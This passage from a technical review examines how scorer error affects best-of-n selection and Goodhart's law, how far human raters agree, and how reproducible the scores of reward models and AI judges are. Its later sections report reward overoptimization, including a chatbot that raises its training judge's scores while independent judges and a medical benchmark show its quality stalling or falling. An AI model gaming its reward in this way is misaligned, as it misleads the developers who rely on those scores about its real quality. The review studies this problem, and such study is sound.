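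Gui and colleagues prove a related result for error that is normally distributed at every level of quality, with a standard deviation that depends on the level. If one level has the widest error, best-of-n returns answers of that quality as n grows, however good or bad they are. This happens because the log probability that an answer at a given level gets a very high score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the error's standard deviation at that level. Quality contributes a term that grows only in proportion to s, so at high enough scores differences in σ outweigh differences in quality. If the level with the widest error is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random.

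They tested this by making the error on the worst answers about 7.4 times as wide as on the best. Quality declined within 512 draws at four of the six correlations, from peaks at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws. At a correlation of 0.5 it fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak. The best possible answer was only 1.73 above average, so the selected answers must have ended up worse than random ones. Even at a correlation of 0.8, where the scorer put 83% of pairs in the right order, quality fell by 0.60. When they reversed the pattern and gave the best answers the widest error, quality was highest at 512 draws at every correlation.

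How different must the spreads be before this matters? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough answer for questions with right and wrong answers. The highest of n normal scores is about the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

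n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers score 0 on average. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 draws, even though the scorer ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 81% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.75, it comes at about 3,000 draws, and with 0.6, at more than 10²¹, too many to ever reach. The formula is approximate and doesn't give the exact peak, but it suggests that a twofold difference in spread is harmful while a slight difference is harmless.

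Yano and colleagues also distinguish how accuracy changes at small n from how it changes at large n. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy at very large n depends on whether right or wrong answers have the wider spread of scores, and the means matter only if the spreads are equal. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise if right answers score lower on average but vary more. A benchmark that counts correctly ordered pairs mostly measures how accuracy changes at small n.

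A reward model plausibly makes larger errors on poor answers, since an answer can be bad in many unusual ways that rarely appear in preference data. But measuring the spread of the errors at each quality level would not rule out a decline in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse answers. In this case, average quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

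### Correlation among the highest-scoring answers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mainly ask instead whether a higher score still means a better answer once a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. When the error is independent of quality, the result again depends on the tail of the error distribution. With uniform quality and exponential error, the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers becomes exactly zero once selection is strict enough, and average quality stops rising. With normal quality and normal error, the correlation also approaches zero, but very slowly. With uniform quality and power-law error, it turns negative before returning to zero, and average quality falls back to its original level.

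The negative correlation comes from how power-law errors behave above a threshold. If the density falls as the fourth power, errors larger than x average 1.5x. Suppose we keep only answers that score above 5. An answer of quality 1 then needs an error above 4. Such errors average 6, so its average score is 7. An answer of quality 0 needs an error above 5. Such errors average 7.5, so its average score is 7.5. Among the answers we keep, the worse one therefore tends to score higher.

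With normal error, selection still works even as the correlation vanishes. The next table shows average quality, in standard deviations above the mean, for independent normal error and a reliability of 0.66.

| Answers kept | Correlation of score and quality among them | Their average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| Top 1% | 0.40 | 2.17 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.34 | 2.74 |
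| Top 0.01% | 0.30 | 3.22 |

The correlation between score and quality falls among the selected outputs because their scores are close together, an effect called range restriction. Average quality still rises, because each equal increase in score adds the same expected amount of quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore defines its terms partly by what happens to quality. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation vanishes but average quality still approaches its maximum. It is weak if quality stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if quality falls to its minimum. Independent normal error is benign. The Laplace and Student-t scorers at the start of this section are both weak cases by this definition, although quality declines with only one of them.

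Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. If quality and error are jointly normal but correlated, the correlation between score and quality still goes to zero among top scores, and average quality still rises, provided that quality varies more than error does. The dependence changes only how fast average quality rises. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.5, each additional point of score raises average quality by 0.67 points when the two are uncorrelated, 0.62 when their covariance is 0.3, and 0.78 when it is −0.3. A simple correlation between error and quality is thus fairly harmless, but dependence that changes the spread or the tail of the error is damaging.

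In the other example, quality follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and very large errors occur almost only on answers close to that minimum. Average quality then falls to zero as selection gets stricter, which is strong Goodhart. It falls faster when the error's overall tail is lighter, because a lighter tail here means that only even worse answers can produce a given large error. A heavier tail is more dangerous when error is independent of quality, but not necessarily when error depends on quality.

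### Verifiers that only pass or fail an answer

Some scorers give only two scores. A set of unit tests, for example, runs a program on a few inputs and either passes or fails it. Best-of-n then returns a random answer from those that passed, or from the whole set if none did. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that such tests are imperfect verifiers, because some incorrect programs pass them.

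*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-n for this case. Suppose 30% of answers are right, and the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Then 27% of all answers are right and pass, and 7% are wrong and pass. The verifier's precision, the share of passing answers that are right, is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Once at least one answer has passed, drawing more answers can't raise the accuracy above this level.

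| n | Accuracy with this verifier | Accuracy with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 65% | 76% |
| 8 | 77% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 99.7% |

This plateau has the same cause as the one with Laplace error. A right answer is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one, and no score is stronger evidence of a right answer than a pass. Quality levels off without declining because the verifier can't give a wrong answer a higher score than all the right ones.

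A verifier can fail right answers or pass wrong ones, and these errors have very different effects. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the verifier never passes a wrong answer, failing right ones only slows best-of-n down. When both errors occur, failing right answers also lowers the plateau, but only a little. In the example, eliminating those failures would raise the plateau from 79% to 81%. Halving the share of wrong answers that pass, from 10% to 5%, would instead raise it to 89%.

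The plateau also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 5% of answers are right and the verifier's error rates stay the same, its precision is 32%. In practice, the error rates may change too. On three sets of programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated an earlier finding that the rate at which wrong programs pass tests is strongly correlated with the accuracy of the model that wrote the programs. A false-positive rate measured on one model's programs may therefore give the wrong plateau for another's.

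## How far human raters agree about model answers

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers typically choose the same one 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Recent figures for expert raters fall in the same range as OpenAI's 2020 figures for hired labelers. These figures are hard to compare, though, because they depend on how close the answers were in quality and on which pairs the researchers excluded before calculating agreement.

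### The early figures

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired labelers to choose the better of two summaries. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On a subset that OpenAI researchers also labeled, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the labelers 77% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* gives 76% as the human agreement rate for summaries, which is close to the rate between labelers and researchers but too high for agreement between two labelers. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, so these rates come from the minority of pairs that several people labeled.

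For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of a wide range of instructions. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose labels OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement.

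Agreement was lower in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, also from 2022, where the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Those pairs may have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

Agreement rates are much lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where each person picked the best of several texts and random choices would have matched well under half the time. The researchers agreed with a labeler 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another.

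### Datasets since 2024

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. The 71.4% rate is no higher than that of OpenAI's labelers in 2020, but the pairs were probably harder, because Lv and colleagues had discarded reports with obvious faults and kept only the two best for each question. They wanted to use the comparisons to teach fine distinctions.

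Other recent rates are slightly higher. In *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), two annotators ranked the answers in each of about 21,700 mostly Chinese conversations and agreed 74% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports almost 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 randomly chosen samples. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators who ranked research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The researchers discarded the cases on which annotators still disagreed.

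Some datasets report agreement only in statistics that correct for chance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used both general and specialist annotators, reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, used a small group of PhD students as annotators and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70.

### From agreement to reliability

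The arcsine formula converts an agreement rate into one rater's reliability if the raters worked independently, chose between two answers without ties, and judged an unfiltered set of pairs. Four of the rates roughly meet these conditions.

| What the raters compared | Agreement | Reliability of one rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research reports, experts, 2026 | 71.4% | 0.62 |
| Summaries, labelers, 2020 | 72% | 0.64 |
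| General instructions, training labelers, 2022 | 72.6% | 0.65 |
| General instructions, second group, 2022 | 77.3% | 0.76 |

OpenAI's summary data allow a rough check of the underlying model. If single labelers match researchers 72% of the time, the normal model predicts that a majority vote of three labelers will match the researchers 75% of the time. The alternative model, in which a labeler is equally likely to be wrong on every pair, predicts 78%. OpenAI measured 77%, which is compatible with both.

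Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would give a reliability of 0.40, but that rate is between researchers and crowdworkers. If the two groups judged by different standards, raters within each group could be more reliable than 0.40 suggests.

Two independent raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if each is wrong 15% of the time, they disagree on about 25% of pairs. Quan mistakes the rate of disagreement for the rate of error in inferring from agreement of 60% to 75% that at least 25% of labels are noise.

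Chance-corrected statistics need a different conversion. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss's kappa extends it to more than two raters. For the research reports, chance agreement is about 50%, so 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43, while the arcsine formula gives a reliability of 0.62. Kappa here is the correlation between the experts' recorded choices, whereas the formula estimates the correlation between the impressions behind those choices. The second correlation is higher because a choice doesn't show how strongly an expert preferred an answer.

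Kappa can also be very low when raters hardly disagree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because, given how often each annotator accepted pairs, they would be expected to agree that often by chance.

Weighted kappa on a rating scale behaves more like a correlation, so it roughly equals the reliability of one rater when raters use the scale in similar ways. By that reading, HelpSteer3's annotators were far more reliable than any raters in the table. Quality control can raise this statistic. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, the first helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.47. Kappa rose to 0.71 after the researchers took several steps, including collecting up to five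 ratings per answer and keeping the three that agreed best.

Keeping only the ratings that agree most can produce agreement even when the ratings are random. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three always match, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. The effect was weaker in HelpSteer2 because its raters used a five-point scale, but 0.47 is still the better estimate of one rater's reliability.

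Removing difficult items also raises agreement. Omni-Reward dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Discussion raises agreement too, and OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of the summaries they had talked over. Raters who have conferred are no longer independent, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence of how reliable each of them is alone.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

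Much of the disagreement depends on the pair being compared rather than on the raters. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe one pair from OpenAI's summary data on which 22 people split 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor attribute such differences largely to the gap in quality between the two summaries in a pair.

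Two raters picked at random from the 22 agree 48% of the time on the first pair of answers and always on the second. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would therefore show 74% agreement, which is about the usual rate. A perfect scorer could match a single rater on only 75% of the pairs in that dataset, though the limit under the normal model would be 81%.

Finding out which pairs of answers people truly disagree about requires many raters per pair, and most datasets have few. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) used texts that an average of 3.4 people had labeled for emotion to estimate how much of a classifier's error was unavoidable because people disagree. Estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method, though a share above 100% is impossible. The only claim that passed all the checks was that at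 least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

In the summary data, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from a basic model, and about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. The arcsine formula gives reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.45, although the first is rougher because one side of those pairs was usually better. If the researchers' errors were equally large in both cases, quality gaps would have to be about 2.3 times as wide in the pairs with a human-written summary to explain the difference in agreement.

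The lower figure is more relevant to optimization because optimization selects among answers from a single system. The earlier calculations of best-of-n gains used a reliability of 0.66. At 0.45, one person choosing the best of 16 answers would gain 1.19 standard deviations of quality instead of 1.43, and each standard deviation would also be smaller.

Dropping close pairs would raise the agreement rate but could make the reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave higher test accuracy than the set with the highest agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement did worst. OpenAI also found that filtering the summary data generally hurt accuracy, and that leaving out workers who often disagreed with others didn't help.

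### Severe raters and differing priorities

When people score answers one at a time, some are harsher than others. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analyzes scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles in OpenAI's data. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers. Raters used seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s that the scores varied little. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

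To correct for harshness, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used item response theory, a family of models with which test developers estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their version, the many-facet Rasch model, also includes the rater:

log(odds of a score of k rather than k − 1) = q − d − s − t

Here q is the quality of the summary, d the difficulty of scoring well on that scale, s the severity of the rater, and t the hurdle between the two scores for that rater. Suppose an average rater is as likely to give a summary a 6 as a 5. A rater who is one unit more severe, with the same hurdle, gives the 6 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. We can estimate s only if raters score some of the same summaries. Otherwise, a rater's low scores could be due to either severity or poor summaries.

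Before the correction, T5, which OpenAI had not trained with human feedback, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system, though they call their analysis a proof of concept.

Such a large change is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model to each source separately, because they couldn't estimate a version that included the sources, so the new ranking depends on whether the separate scales are comparable. The correction matters much less for pairwise preference labels, because a rater's severity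 affects both answers about equally.

Raters can also agree about each quality of an answer but disagree about which qualities matter most. Quan had three annotators compare 200 pairs of creative texts. For some pairs they only chose the better text, and for the others they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. They agreed more often about the individual qualities than about which text was better overall, but scoring the qualities first made them agree more often about the better text. Scoring may have made them more careful. It may also have taught them the same priorities, which would raise agreement without bringing the labels closer to what users want.

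### Repeat judgments and different groups

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who made 75 of their choices a second time changed 24 of them. The reliability of 0.54 calculated earlier from this result assumes every change was a reversal from one answer to the other. But participants could also call the two answers "about the same", and switching to that option would have counted as a change.

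Participants chose "about the same" in 18% of the main study's judgments. If they did so equally often on the repeat, more than half of the 24 changed answers were ties. They would then have repeated their first choice in 83% of the remaining cases, which gives a reliability of 0.86. Since people had a clear favorite the first time in all 75 cases, ties were probably rarer than 18% on the repeat, and the true reliability lies between the two estimates.

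There is less evidence about lasting differences between groups of raters. For the 2022 instruction data, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned applied to the other labelers too. But all the groups worked under the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so the result may not hold for people outside that workforce.

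Annotators' ratings may also differ because their employers trained them differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company tended to call an answer "better" or "much better", while those from another more often wrote "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the first company had taught its annotators to give stronger judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that some preferences were ill-defined or not universal even under structured annotation rules, and questions whether a single reward model can capture them all.

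### One judge against one person and against four

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, four people and an AI judge scored 168 images from 0 to 2 on how well they matched a description. Pairs of people gave the same score 58% of the time, and their weighted kappa averaged 0.531. Some people were much stricter than others, with average scores from 0.82 to 1.26. This kind of rater noise lowers a scorer's measured agreement with people.

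The judge's weighted kappa with individual people averaged 0.556. Treating these kappas as correlations, Spearman's attenuation formula removes the effect of noise in one person's scores:

0.556 / √0.531 = 0.76

The judge's correlation with the average of the four people was 0.698. That average is more reliable, at 0.819 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so it needs less correction:

0.698 / √0.819 = 0.77

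The two observed figures are far apart, but they imply nearly the same correlation between the judge and the average opinion of many such raters. One person's scores would correlate with that opinion at √0.531, or 0.73, so the judge tracks it about as well as the average of 1.3 people's scores would. Combining raters' verdicts also reduces noise, which must account for much of the judge's higher kappa against the majority, 0.73, although the attenuation formula doesn't strictly apply to a majority verdict.

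The researchers conclude that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. The calculation supports this for random error on these images. But they chose the images so that each of the judge's three scores was equally common, and a sample with such a wide spread tends to produce higher correlations than ordinary images would.

The judge also had a bias that these correlations didn't show. The study tested whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. In a second round with 40 new prompts, the judge scored images made from a short, accurate description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own longer plan. Two people who rated the same images saw a difference of only 0.03.

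## How reproducible the scores of reward models and AI judges are

How reproducible an automatic scorer's scores are depends on what changes between scorings. A developer can test a reward model by retraining it on new labels. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers by written instructions, and the developer can test it by repeating the request, rewording the instructions or switching to another model. These tests can give very different results for the same scorer.

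### Two reward models from one set of preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers split their preference data into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They used reinforcement learning to optimize chatbots against one model (the train model) and scored the answers with the other (the test model). Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, so the researchers subtracted from each model's scores its average on a common set of examples.

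The train and test reward models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the train model scored the chatbot's answers higher than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Measurement theory predicts some gap between the train and test scores from the start. Suppose the two models' scores have the same spread, are jointly normal and correlate at r among answers to the same prompt. Then, by the argument behind Kelley's formula, selecting answers by train score raises the test score by r times the gain in train score, however strong the selection. If r is 0.8, the gain in test score would be 80% of the gain in train score throughout training. Bai and colleagues instead found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly at first and then diverged, so the scores must have agreed less on the answers that training produced later.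 *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same pattern in retrained reward models, whose scores diverged more when they rated a system optimized against one of them.

When a gap opens between the two models' scores, the test score may still be rising, only more slowly, so the gap doesn't show that quality has begun to fall. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way, which would leave no gap. Both were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions, so the test detects only errors that depend on which half of the labels a model was trained on.

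Crowdworkers provided a more independent check in a separate training run. They preferred the later versions of the chatbot, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the chatbots, while the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations. The reward model also became less accurate as the answers improved, as expected from range restriction. It matched 74% of human choices between answers from the early chatbots, 70% between answers selected by best-of-n, and 67% between answers from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

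Retraining a reward model on the same labels is a weaker test of reproducibility. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and had them score answers from 1 to 20. On chat questions, the ten scores for a preferred answer had a median variance of 3.81, and the difference between the preferred and rejected answers had an average variance of 2.37. If the errors on the two answers had been independent, the variance of the difference would have been about twice that of a single score, so much of the disagreement was an offset shared by both answers, which couldn't affect the choice between them. On reasoning questions, the variance of the difference was only 0.09. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) made a similar ten-model comparison and also concluded that constant offsets could not explain all the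 disagreement.

Nobody seems to have repeated the split-data test with a current model, although Lambert still uses such a split to illustrate overoptimization. The closest recent experiments check the training judge's scores against those of other AI judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a chatbot trained against GPT-4o-mini earned steadily higher scores from that judge, while its scores from a panel of stronger judges levelled off. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training and panel scores stayed close together, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

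Even very light training can raise the training judge's scores more than another judge's. In *Autorubric* (2026), the KL divergence stayed below 0.003 nats. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 according to the judge used in training and from 0.772 to 0.795 according to another judge, a gain about 59% as large. With only 81 prompts, the difference could be chance. *Autorubric* also used the training judge's scores to choose which version of the chatbot to compare, which favors versions that judge mistakenly scored too high.

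### Language models as essay markers

Essay marking provides the most detailed evidence on AI judges because many judges can mark the same essays several times. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve language models from four companies marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked every essay in its set at least three times.

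On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. But all twelve judges correlated about equally well with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. Two trained human markers of the English essays differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

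An analysis of variance of the Portuguese marks separates severity from other disagreement:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- |
| Essay, within a prompt | 56.7% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% |
| Repeat run | 7.8% |
| Prompt | 3.5% |
| Judge by prompt | 1.0% |

These shares give different coefficients for different uses. If a developer wants to rank answers to one prompt and always uses the same judge, that judge's consistent tendency to score particular essays higher or lower than other judges do counts as signal, and one run has a coefficient of (56.7 + 14.3)/78.8, or 0.90. If the developer could equally have used any of the twelve judges, that tendency counts as error and the coefficient drops to 56.7/78.8, or 0.72. If the scores themselves matter as well as the ranking, differences in severity between judges also count as error and the coefficient is 0.59.

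Having the same judge mark repeatedly helps little. One judge's reliability as a substitute for the whole panel is 0.72 with a single run and would rise only to 0.80 with unlimited runs, while three different judges, each marking once, reach 0.89. If a typical single judge correlates with the human marks at 0.52, even an unlimited number of similar judges would correlate at only about 0.61. Noise in the human marks and errors shared between the judges keep that correlation below 1.

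Sunkavalli distinguishes consistency from accuracy in the same way. Nine of the judges reached a self-consistency coefficient of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three reached it with two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's marks were further from the human marks than the two humans' marks were from each other.

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change the scores considerably. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, and replacing an Amazon model with its successor raised it by 125. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human markers, also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement. The new versions may not have ranked essays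 differently, because kappa also drops when two markers use different parts of the scale. Between the two Sonnet versions, the correlation with human marks hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.53.

Another prediction concerned halo, the tendency of a marker's overall impression to influence the marks for separate qualities such as grammar and argument. The planned comparison suggested that the AI judges had more halo than trained humans, but it compared judges on the Brazilian exam with humans on the English one. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English essays, the judges had less halo than the humans. This check came after the planned result was known, so the question remains open. Asking for each quality's mark in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo. Halo matters for reward systems that add up scores on several criteria, because errors caused by a common impression don't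 average out across the criteria.

Song and colleagues had two trained humans and seven language models each mark the same 120 essays, which 30 students wrote for an advanced Chinese exam. With two markers and four tasks, two of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models.

| One marker, one task | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, same task every time | 0.75 | 0.54 |
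| Emails, same task every time | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Stories, task may change | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Emails, task may change | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The AI markers in this study differed less than the humans in average severity, but they were less reliable because they disagreed more about which students had written well. Sunkavalli found the opposite for severity. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues gave their models marked sample essays, which show what each level of the scale means. Estimates of human severity from two people are also very rough. The seven models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, so some of their disagreement probably reflects differences in ability, and current models might disagree less.

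### Panels of judges that agree with one another

A panel of AI judges can produce highly reliable scores that differ from people's ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. Eight people had already rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates summary quality from rater severity, to the models' ratings and to the people's ratings separately.

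The AI panel's quality estimates had a reliability of 0.948 and the human panel's had 0.859. Most of this difference comes from the number of raters, since the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that 17 people like these eight would have reached about 0.93. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372. Correcting for unreliability in both panels raises this to

0.372 / √(0.948 × 0.859) = 0.41

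so random error explains little of the disagreement. The models and the people were consistently measuring somewhat different things.

The choice of raters explains more. When Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. But the human and AI panels still had trouble with different summaries. After allowing for quality and severity, the full AI panel's ratings were unusually erratic on 75% of the judgments about consistency with the article, compared with 51% for the human panel. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI panel and 57% for the human panel. A correlation between overall scores would not show that the AI judges are weakest at checking facts.

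In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found much closer agreement about hate speech. They had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 comments, and the resulting ranking of the comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the ranking based on human ratings. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, a higher response did not consistently require a more hateful comment, even though the models agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). This flaw would matter if a developer turned the responses into rewards for KL-penalized training, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

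### A coefficient that describes the answers

All these studies varied the judge. Some coefficients require only one judge and one run, so they take little compute, but they are easy to misread. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer stated a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing fact with a plausible sentence about the same topic. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdict for every fact was known.

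Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which facts each answer contained and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It got 4.72% of these verdicts wrong. Zhu then computed the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that dates from 1937. It is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

Here K is the number of items, pⱼ the share of answers credited with item j, and s² the variance of the total scores. For the correct verdicts, the sum is about 2.47 and s² is about 4.67, so KR-20 is about 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

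KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored about the same. The judge's low value is therefore not evidence that it grades poorly. Both values are low because whether an answer states one fact only weakly predicts whether it states another.

Zhu then simulated sets of answers, some of which varied more in completeness than others. In the narrowest set, every answer had a 50% chance of stating any given fact. In the widest, this chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers.

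| Chance that an answer states a fact | KR-20, no judge error | KR-20, 4.72% error | KR-20, 20% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% for every answer | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.325 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.457 |

With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers, because they affect how strongly the items correlate. If the chance of stating a fact is spread evenly over a range of width w, the correlation between two items is w²/3. Random errors at a rate e multiply that correlation by (1 − 2e)², which is 0.82 at an error rate of 4.72%. The judge's errors therefore reduce the correlation by 18%, while changing w can move it anywhere from zero to 0.21. For ten items, the Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.52 and 0.68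 for the last two rows, as in the simulation.

Real judges' errors can also raise the coefficient. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but its actual errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which brought the coefficient back up to 0.52. A judge that is too generous to the same answer on several items makes those items look more consistent with each other. The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is therefore partly a coincidence. With only 13 questions in the usable data, the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

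The other two coefficients, which are estimates about pass-or-fail decisions, were also mediocre for the error-free verdicts, ranging from 0.54 to 0.68 for one and from 0.75 to 0.85 for the other. The judge's actual pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time.

A reliability coefficient can't describe the scorer if the scorer stayed the same throughout data collection. The judge is then a hidden facet in Brennan's sense, and its errors are mixed with real differences between answers. Zhu cites one published paper that treated a reliability below 0.7 as evidence that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. That paper did vary the instructions, but its coefficient still depended on how much the answers differed, so the same judge could meet or miss the 0.7 threshold depending on the test set.

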